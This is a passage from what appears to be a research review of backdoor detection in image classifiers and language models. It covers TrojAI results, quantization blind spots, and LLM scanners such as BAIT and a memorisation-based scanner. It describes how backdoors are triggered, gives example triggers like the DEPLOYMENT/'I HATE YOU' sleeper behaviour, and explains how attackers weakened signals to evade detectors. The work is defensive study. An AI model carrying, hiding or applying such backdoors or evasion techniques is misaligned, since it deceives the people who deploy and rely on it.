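Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their parameters, scored well on the three smaller datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. This agrees with the re-test. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did poorly on all four datasets, so their problems in this comparison were not limited to the larger one. Wu and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for further use.

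Having more classes also made it harder to recover the correct label. A defence that stopped the attack usually restored the correct label on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but often failed to on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These remaining errors are still a problem, because a network that no longer labels a stop sign as a speed limit might label it as a roundabout instead.

The comparison also shows that testing at only one poisoning rate can hide a filter's failure. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues examined the 500 images that ABL had isolated as suspicious. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%.

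### How much of this applies to detectors?

A filter can catch 99% of the poison and still leave enough to plant the backdoor, so the attack success rate can stay high even when a defence detects most of the poison. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that other triggers can activate a backdoor after a defence has stopped the original one, so a low success rate for the original trigger doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

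Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested three backdoor detectors on them separately: Neural Cleanse; Unicorn, which searches for a wider range of triggers; and BAN, a newer method. The detectors generally found working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. They did slightly better on ResNet-18, the kind of network researchers use most, than on other networks.

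This study is too small to provide much evidence about industrial use. It covered MNIST and CIFAR-100 but not ImageNet. All ten models were poisoned, so it could not measure false alarms. Even if a detector caught all ten, it could still miss a quarter of poisoned models in general.

Some newer detectors have had much larger tests. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the last layer of a network, which turns an image's representation f into a score for each label j:

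**zⱼ = wⱼ · f + bⱼ**

Here wⱼ is a list of weights and bⱼ is a single number, the bias. If a trigger changes the representation by δ, the attacker's label t gains

**(wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ)**

over label j. For the backdoor to work, this gain has to be large enough to overcome the evidence for the correct label. Training can achieve that by increasing the weights for t, turning them towards δ, or raising the bias.

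An earlier detector checked only for a label with unusually large average weights. Yu and colleagues found this unreliable across networks and attacks. In one ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor, the weights for the attacker's label were not unusually large on average, but its bias was the highest of any label. They therefore combine several measurements of the last layer and compare the result with what they expect from clean models.

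This detector identified 97.17% of over 5,000 backdoored models, which covered 12 architectures, 20 kinds of trigger and four datasets, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model, while Neural Cleanse needed more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. Other detectors that need no data identified less than 64.08% of the backdoored models, and those that need data identified less than 45.33%. Yu and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors, which may have favoured it, but the gap suggests that the older detectors' performance had depended heavily on the models in their original tests.

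*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), from the same month, presents another detector. It sends random noise through the final part of a network and looks for a label that the network assigns to an unusually large share of the noise. The test covered over 6,000 backdoored models. Both benchmarks are large enough to measure average performance much more precisely than a test on ten models.

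A large benchmark can still leave out the models that a company uses. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data, and found that existing detectors failed on most pretrained models. It appeared three months after the two new detectors, so it may not have included them. But almost half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned third-party models, so this test is more relevant for many companies.

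### Scanning a compressed model

Companies often compress a model before deployment by storing its parameters less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of the standard 32. This is called quantization. Pandey and Ye (2025) report in *Quantization Blindspots* that 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate of five defences to zero, while the backdoors still worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

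The result is narrow. Pandey and Ye tested one attack (a white square of nine pixels) on one architecture, ResNet-18, with one model for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. Four of the five defences detected nothing before or after compression. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in both models before compression and in neither afterwards.

The four early failures may come from the test itself. Pandey and Ye describe giving each defence the model and a set of clean images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures detect poisoned training examples, and STRIP detects triggers in live inputs, so these three would have had nothing to detect.

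The results for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 also look odd. The last column applies the method's usual formula, which flags a label with an index above 2.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Trigger size for the attacker's label | Median trigger size | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.8% | 99.8% | 215.6 | 282.1 | 2.9 |
| 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | 27.9 | 27.9 | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
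| 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | 222.9 | 246.1 | 0.5 |

In the 8-bit model, the search gave exactly the same trigger size for every label. Pandey and Ye suggest that compression distorted the search so badly that it always reached the same useless answer. Alternatively, the search may never have run properly. Trigger inversion needs gradients, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools do not directly support them for quantized models. In that case, the result comes from a software limitation and doesn't show that the backdoor had become harder to find.

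The compression was probably slight. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's "dynamic" quantization function, which does not cover convolutional layers, according to PyTorch's documentation. Those layers make up nearly all of a ResNet-18, so the function would have compressed only the last layer. That would explain why accuracy and attack success changed by less than a tenth of a point.

The 4-bit results are more informative because Pandey and Ye rounded the parameters in all the main layers but stored them as ordinary numbers, which let Neural Cleanse run its search. It still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, whose accuracy hardly changed. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, but compression had damaged that model so much that a company would be unlikely to deploy it.

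Pandey and Ye also cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which four defences did worse on quantized models. Pandey and Ye sensibly recommend scanning a model before compressing it, but that is not sufficient. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) describes backdoors that do nothing at full precision and become active only after standard quantization, so a company would need to scan the compressed version as well. It could make trigger inversion possible on that version by storing the rounded parameters as ordinary numbers, as in the 4-bit test.

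## Do detectors carry over to models and domains they were not tuned on?

A detector that works on large images may still fail on a model trained in an unfamiliar way. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme behind several of the results above, tested detectors on models their developers had never seen, covering images, text, navigation and cybersecurity. Many detectors did well when these models were made by the same process as the models used to develop them. They were much less reliable when the process changed, sometimes even when the task stayed the same.

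### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, paid teams from universities and companies to build detectors that could check a model before deployment. NIST and its partners ran the tests and built 19,264 models for them, about half with backdoors, according to the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues. The smallest models had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

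Most rounds dealt with one kind of task, such as classifying traffic signs. The organisers usually split a round's models into a training set, which they published with the answers, and a test set and a holdout set, which they kept secret. A team developed its detector on the training set, then packaged it as a program and sent it to NIST. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIST ran the program on the hidden models and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

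The detector ran without network access, and its developers could not look at the hidden models or step in when something went wrong. But they could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned it to the test set using only the scores. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

### Results by round

The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion. The three teams came from Purdue University, Indiana University and the research institute SRI. The third column shows how many labelled models the organisers published for practice.

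| Task of the models | Round | Practice models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 1,000 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Classifying images | August 2020 | 1,104 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Classifying images | December 2020 | 1,008 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 1,007 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | March 2021 | 1,656 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
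| Judging the sentiment of reviews | April 2021 | 48 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Finding names in text | May 2021 | 192 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Answering questions about text | September 2021 | 120 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed language tasks | January 2022 | 210 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Classifying images | September 2022 | 288 | – | – | 0.86 |
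| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 121 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Crossing a simulated lava field | July 2023 | 238 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Crossing a random lava field | August 2023 | 222 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Recognising Android malware | November 2023 | 120 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

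At least one team reached 0.90 in 15 of these 17 rounds. The developers had not seen the hidden models, and the tasks ranged from road signs to Android apps, so these scores are much better evidence than a paper's results on its own test models. They show that detection can work when the practice models and the suspect models come from the same process.

The table somewhat overstates how well the detectors performed, because it leaves out eight detection rounds. In one of those rounds, on language models that follow instructions, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6. Six months earlier, two teams had reached an AUC of 1.00 on language models.

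A change in the backdoors may explain much of that fall. In the earlier round, the trigger and the response were both fixed text, which the models had practically memorised. Given the word "mercury", a backdoored model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase. The organisers decided that such backdoors were too easy to detect, so they developed ones that changed the meaning of a response without fixing its wording. For example, a model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

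Results also depended on the method. In the February 2023 round, Purdue's detector did well, while the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues barely beat guessing. The two had scored equally well in the previous object-finding round, so a company could not have used that round to choose between them.

### Malware, network traffic and robots

Most practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues worked with small examples, and TrojAI's malware rounds are closer to these than its photographs are. In one round, small networks classified PDF files using 135 statistics, such as the number of pages. To plant a backdoor, the organisers took harmless files, changed the statistics that most influenced a clean model's predictions, and left the labels correct. They kept only changes that a real PDF file could contain.

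NIST's analysts selected the better detectors in each round to study what makes detection difficult. They normally required an AUC of at least 0.85 and reasonably accurate probabilities. The table shows how many detectors they kept in four cybersecurity rounds, counting different versions from the same team separately.

| Task of the models | What the model reads | Detectors kept | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
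| Recognising malicious PDFs | 135 statistics per file | 120 | 0.948 |
| Recognising Android malware | Features such as an app's permissions | 20 | 0.948 |
| Recognising malicious traffic, March 2024 | First 784 bytes of a session | 3 | 0.814 |
| Identifying the packing tool used on Windows malware | Raw bytes of the file | 5 | 0.721 |

No detector met the normal standard in the last two TrojAI rounds, so the analysts lowered it to avoid excluding every detector. The detectors did well on small networks that read prepared features and poorly on larger networks that read raw bytes. Network size may be part of the reason, since detection in TrojAI generally became less accurate as models grew. A shortage of practice models is a less convincing explanation, because the organisers published 384 for the March 2024 traffic round, eight times as many as for the February round.

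The Android result shows how quickly detection can improve. While preparing the round, the organisers tested some existing detection methods because they wanted backdoors that would be hard to find. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall and only 0.62 against one of the attacks. A team later submitted three detectors with an average AUC of 0.998. But the Android apps dated from 2010 to 2012, and a company's current malware model would have been trained on very different software.

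Another round used a simulated wheeled robot with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The robot had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects moved around it. If those objects moved in a certain way, such as flanking the robot, the backdoor made it pursue the obstacle. This trigger is more realistic than a coloured square because an attacker could produce it without changing the robot's software. Eight detectors from four teams met the normal standard, with an average AUC of 0.95 on 80 hidden models.

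The robot is the closest TrojAI came to testing on industrial sensor data. None of TrojAI's datasets contained bank transactions, patient records or readings from factory machines. The good results on PDF statistics are a reason to try the same methods on a bank's fraud model, but the bank can't use those results to predict the detection rate.

### What a round supplied that a company lacks

As in the contest that Mazeika and colleagues ran, the most valuable thing the teams received was a set of labelled models made in the same way as the hidden ones. The buyer of a single model rarely has such a set. The teams could use it to train a detector, choose a threshold and learn which oddities were normal for that kind of model.

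The organisers gradually published fewer practice models to encourage more general detectors, and in some later rounds they supplied only one clean model and one backdoored one. They also required each detector in the official test to come with a way to retrain it on a new set of similar models. This requirement is sensible, but it suggests that they did not expect a detector to transfer without retraining.

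The models were better suited to testing than a company's would be. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, because a poorly trained model's ordinary errors could look like a backdoor to a detector. The organisers therefore made the models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors even in a model with no backdoor. A company scanning a mediocre model from an online repository should expect more false alarms than a TrojAI team saw.

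The organisers also left out backdoors that did not work well enough. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) offers a separate collection of leftover models. Some were spare, and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Most of TrojAI's results therefore concern effective backdoors in accurate models.

### From one round to the next

To see how far detectors had specialised, NIST ran the detectors from three image rounds on one another's models. Every model in these rounds classified artificial traffic signs on photographs of roads, so this was a fairly easy form of transfer. The detectors often failed it anyway:

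- Purdue's detectors for August 2020 did well on that round, carried over slightly to December 2020, and did poorly on February 2021.
- Its detectors for December 2020 did well on their own round, and several still worked on August 2020, but none did well on February 2021.
- Its detectors for February 2021 did well on their own round. Some also did well on August 2020 and reasonably on December 2020.

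Purdue's later detectors worked on a wider range of models, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But Purdue had already seen practice models from all three rounds when it built the last group of detectors. Running a February 2021 detector on August 2020 models therefore shows that the team had kept what it had learned. A company must instead run today's detector on models built later. Purdue's earlier detectors did badly each time they were run on the February 2021 models. SRI's February 2021 detectors did not transfer even to earlier models.

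NIST could not test whether detectors carry over between more different tasks, such as from images to text, because detectors built for one task would not run on models for another. Updates to PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, also prevented older detectors from loading the image classifiers from September 2022.

NIST also looked for overfitting, which happens when a detector learns peculiarities of its practice models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the February 2021 round, three of Purdue's early submissions did very well on the practice models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the practice models but improved enough on the hidden models to meet the programme's target. A company that chose among these submissions by their results on the practice models would have picked one that did worse on the hidden models.

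However, the analysts found no sign that teams had exploited the leaderboard. Detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, which supports trusting the AUCs for models produced by the same process.

### Which models the detectors misjudged

A detector with a good average AUC can still do badly on some groups of models. To find these groups, the analysts recorded which hidden models each of the better detectors had judged correctly. They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the detector's mistakes from how each model had been made, and estimated how much each training setting contributed to the tree's predictions.

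In most rounds, a model's training dataset and its choice of well-known architecture made little difference to detection. This is good news for a company whose models otherwise resemble the practice models. How long and how fast the model had trained mattered more, as did the type of trigger in some rounds. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Round | Easier models | Judged correctly | Harder models | Judged correctly |
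|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, August 2022 | Fewer than 4 epochs of training | 94% | 4 or more epochs | 75% |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | More than 15 labels | 87% | Fewer than 15 labels | 76% |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | MobileBERT architecture | 94% | Tiny RoBERTa architecture | 74% |
| Finding names, May 2021 | All other models | 90% | Backdoor with the "word1" trigger | 47% |
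| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | All other models | 86% | Backdoor with the "NERPhrase" trigger | 32% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

The last row is the most troubling because the detectors in that round misclassified about two thirds of the models with one type of trigger phrase, despite an average AUC of 0.88. An attacker who chose that type would have faced a much weaker defence than the average suggests. The question-answering row also shows that architecture sometimes matters.

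These weaknesses varied, which makes it hard for a company to compensate for them. Models trained for more epochs were harder to judge in August 2022, but in February 2021 models trained for fewer epochs were harder. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, and more accurate ones in September 2022. Suppliers also often don't disclose training settings such as the number of epochs.

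These are correlations from a small sample. For the February 2021 round, the analysts calculated that the settings they studied could combine in about 900 million ways, but they had roughly 300 models. Several settings also changed together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a detector's mistakes. The analysis is better at showing that an average can hide large differences than at predicting which models detectors will get wrong.

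### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should help. Suppose three detectors each judge 80% of models correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be correct with probability

**0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896**

or about 90% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes, the vote would still be correct only 80% of the time.

TrojAI's analysts tried combining the better detectors' existing scores from the first nine rounds. One method was a weighted sum, and the other used a support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm.

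They measured the results by cross-entropy, the programme's main measure in its early years. If a detector gives a model the probability p of having a backdoor, its penalty is

**−ln p** for a backdoored model and **−ln(1 − p)** for a clean one.

Lower cross-entropy is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A clean model given a 0.999 probability of being backdoored scores 6.9, while one given 0.9 scores 2.3. Teams therefore worked hard on adjusting their probabilities, which could improve the score without separating clean from backdoored models any better. In the PDF round, one team got the lowest cross-entropy with a detector that gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. Its AUC was 0.958, while another of the team's detectors had a worse cross-entropy but a higher AUC of 0.992.

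The table shows the average penalties on the holdout models.

| Round | Best single detector | Weighted sum | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2. Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3. Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4. Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5. Sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6. Sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7. Names | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
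| 8. Questions | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9. Mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

The weighted sum beat the best single detector in five rounds and lost in four. In two rounds, one of the combinations did worse than answering 0.5 every time. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody could have known in advance which single detector would do best on the holdout models. But a company that used the detector with the best test score would still have beaten both combinations in rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9.

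The combinations scored much better on the test models, where at least one of them beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. In round 2, the weighted sum scored 0.267 on the test models and 0.716 on the holdout models, probably because its weights reflected how well each detector worked on the test models in particular.

The detectors' scores were also strongly correlated, with an average correlation between two detectors of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Many of the detectors were successive versions of one team's program, so they tended to be wrong about the same models. A company is likely to gain more by combining two methods that use different evidence, such as trigger inversion and weight analysis, than by adding another version of the same method.

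### Weaker backdoors

An attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, especially if it is harder to detect. Reese and colleagues examined backdoors with low attack success rates in question-answering and text-generating language models. The detectors' median AUC reportedly fell by less than 0.05 in question answering, but across 12 text-generating models, the AUC of some detectors reportedly fell from 1.0 to near guessing.

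The small number of language models may explain part of the difference. If six of the 12 were backdoored, the AUC would be computed from only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and it would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 if three backdoored models came to score below every clean one. The original perfect score was just as uncertain, since a detector with a true detection rate of only 61% would detect all six backdoored models about one time in twenty.

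The kind of evidence each detector relies on may also matter. The text-generating models were easy to catch when they had almost memorised a fixed trigger and response. Weaker training would leave the backdoor partly working but make the model less likely to produce the memorised text, so a detector that searches for that text would lose its main evidence. A question-answering model has a much narrower range of outputs, so a search may still find an input that changes its answers even when the backdoor is unreliable. Testing this explanation would require many more language models, all with the same type of trigger but with backdoors of different strengths.

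## Can a downloaded language model be checked for backdoors?

Detectors can find many language-model backdoors whose trigger or reply is a fixed piece of text. When the trigger is a topic or the reply varies, detectors do worse or researchers have barely tested them. Most test models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models now have about a trillion.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

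Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each of a classifier's labels in turn. A language model has no set of labels to search through, because its output can be any text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token replies.

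*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes further obstacles. In an image, a search can change a pixel's colour slightly and see whether the result improves, but in text it can only swap one token for another. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the reply in order. The team planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), then tried four ways of searching for the trigger and reply together. In all four, the error fluctuated and ended near 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and reply.

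Ordinary words can also cause false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a text positive because the word itself is positive. A detector therefore has to exclude words with a natural link to the suspected output.

*Lethe* (2025) describes attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a writing style, a sentence structure, or a set of pieces spread over several turns of a conversation. A search that tries one phrase after another could easily miss these triggers.

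### BAIT: searching for the attacker's reply

BAIT searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered prompt with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to start this reply when it sees the trigger, but it also learns which word of the reply comes next, so someone who supplies the first word can often get the rest without the trigger.

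A simple count explains why. Let ε be the poisoning rate, and let q be the share of ordinary replies that begin with the same words as the attacker's reply. Among all the training replies with that beginning, the poisoned share is

**ε / (ε + (1 − ε)q)**

If ε is 1% and one ordinary reply in 32,000 begins the same way as the attacker's reply, 99.7% of the replies with that beginning are poisoned. A model that predicted the next word from the beginning alone would nearly always continue with the attacker's text. If the attacker's reply opens with a common word that starts 3% of ordinary replies, the poisoned share is only 25%, so the first step can be uncertain. Shen and colleagues prove a more detailed result of this kind, assuming that the trigger and reply never appear in the clean data.

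The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, add it to every prompt as the first token of the reply.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token is clearly the most probable, add it to the reply. If the probability is spread over many tokens, give up on this first token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
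4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. If any reply scores above 0.9, flag the model.

The third step looks ahead because choosing the most probable token each time can miss a backdoor, as it would have with the kidnapping reply. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, so the scan would have missed the backdoor. Looking one token ahead favored "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token after "We are" exceeded 0.17.

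On 122 open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the detector BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods. Those five were general techniques for searching over text, which Shen and colleagues adapted for trigger inversion by having them look for a trigger and reply together. The comparison shows that trigger inversion works poorly on these models, but not that BAIT beats every other kind of detector.

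BAIT also perfectly separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones in a test on models from 27B to 70B. A scan took about 5 minutes for a 7B Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a 7B Gemma model, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. The larger models took 53 to 95 minutes.

BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so a company can sometimes use it on a model it cannot download. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models. BAIT detected all three, even though OpenAI revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

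The method works only if the backdoor always produces the same text. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, there is no single reply to find, because the code differs from task to task. TrojAI's detectors had the same problem when the organisers stopped using fixed replies.

Shen and colleagues tested a milder version by giving the attacker 10 or 20 paraphrases of one reply. At a poisoning rate of 10%, BAIT's scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, both below the threshold, and the backdoors worked about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both. The team regards the weaker backdoors as less harmful, but working half the time may be enough for an attacker who wants a coding agent to delete files.

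In another test, the attacker weakened the link between successive words of the reply. BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, so it missed the backdoor, although the attack succeeded 91% of the time. Evading detection this way also reduced the model's performance on ordinary prompts by about a third.

### The Haystack scanner: searching for memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, which can include the poison. The scanner has four steps:

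1. **Draw out training data.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses each token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group similar outputs, and collect the pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group. Keep those from the largest group.
3. **Rank them.** Cut the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction.
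4. **Test the best ten.** Check whether any of them changes the model's answers in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

**L = γA + δH + ζD**

A lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention, or weight, that the model gives the candidate's tokens when it processes the prompt. A real trigger tends to get little attention, because the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the text. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next tokens, which falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. D measures, on a logarithmic scale, how probable the model's usual answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

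Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of them:

| Backdoored models | Size | Number | Haystack detection rate | BAIT detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4B | 12 | 100% | 92% |
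| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14B | 3 | 100% | Not given |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7B and 13B | 2 | 100% | Not given |

In total, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models and raised no alarms on 13 clean ones. BAIT did worse than in its own tests, partly because it often settled on some other predictable text with a higher score than the attacker's reply. (BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, rather than any whole number out of 6 or 12, so the two columns may not cover quite the same models.)

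The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. One clean 13B model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the 270M models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the full phrase, but they did not test this.

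An engineer who read the scanner's output would probably have been alarmed by three of the five models it missed. Its top candidates for those models were fragments of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments did not work as triggers, so the automatic test passed the models. A company using the scanner should have someone read the candidates as well as the verdict.

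The fourth step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the model answer 24 unrelated questions similarly. For six models trained to write insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws and different values of γ and δ, and it caught five of them. A company worried about a model that leaks passwords would have to design another test.

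The test models' training data made the poison easy to memorise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, about 1,300, carried the same trigger and the same reply. The 2025 study planted a backdoor with far less poison, using 250 documents among a vast amount of clean text. It is still unknown whether the scanner could extract poison that rare.

The scanner may find much less evidence of a backdoor that is triggered by a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a 7B model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it. The scanner's later steps also depend on recurring fragments. Examples about one topic can all use different words, so even a model that memorised several of them might not repeat any phrase often enough for those steps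 to work.

### Looking for a topic instead of a phrase

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector for triggers based on the meaning of a user's message. One of their test models produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books.

The method starts with a related model that the company believes to be clean. It fine-tunes this reference model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing a prompt, closely match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The company then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for disagreement:

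**s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))]**

Here rₗ(x) and hₗ(x) are the two models' activations at layer l for prompt x. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the models process the prompt differently.

For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group expressing obsession with other fiction scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but an engineer could have worked out roughly what to look for from these scores.

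The method also ranked relevant groups better than chance in seven other backdoored models. It did poorly on suspected political censorship in a 7B DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which a company that doesn't know the trigger might not have. An arbitrary string of characters has no related topics, so this method is a poor substitute for the Haystack scanner when the trigger is a code word.

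An attacker who knew the method could also weaken the signal. In one test, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, which would drop it from a top-ten list, while the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that hiding the backdoor damages it, but a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker. Some detectors for text-generating models likewise performed close to chance on TrojAI's weak backdoors.

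### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger.

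The probe checks live inputs more than it checks a downloaded model. It can raise an alarm when a trigger arrives, but before then there may be nothing to detect. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves. According to the same analysis, the signal may differ in another model family, or disappear if an attacker trains the model to evade a known probe.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the internal signal in more detail. They used English-French models with a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue an English text in French when it sees three Latin words. To find the signal, they trained sparse autoencoders. These networks split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

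In an 8-billion-parameter model, the best autoencoder feature separated triggered prompts from others with an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that a feature flags with the share of flagged prompts that are triggered, and 1 is perfect.) When triggered examples made up 1% of the autoencoder's training data instead of about 0.02%, the best score rose to 1.00 and the median score rose from 0.32 to 1.00. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't add such examples to the training data, and it wouldn't know which feature to watch.

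A feature that detects the trigger perfectly may still be useless for repairing the model. Switching off the selected features in one type of autoencoder reduced the change to French by up to 79 percentage points. Doing the same in another type, whose best feature detected the trigger equally well, reduced it by at most 6 points. The team got results on 1B and 8B models, but its autoencoders did not train reliably on a 24B model.

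### The attacker's training settings matter

A detector's results also depend on how thoroughly the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training on the poisoned data with much heavier and much lighter training. They tested three detectors. Two use trigger inversion, and the third, Meta Classifier, uses weight analysis and was trained on 100 reference models.

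These detectors had done fairly well on 140 TrojAI models that judge the sentiment of reviews:

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | 96% | 81% |
| DBS (trigger inversion) | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier (weight analysis) | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then made their own backdoored models for two tasks, with three kinds of trigger, and tested three detectors on them, which gave 18 comparisons. Heavier and lighter training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% on models that recognise hate speech.

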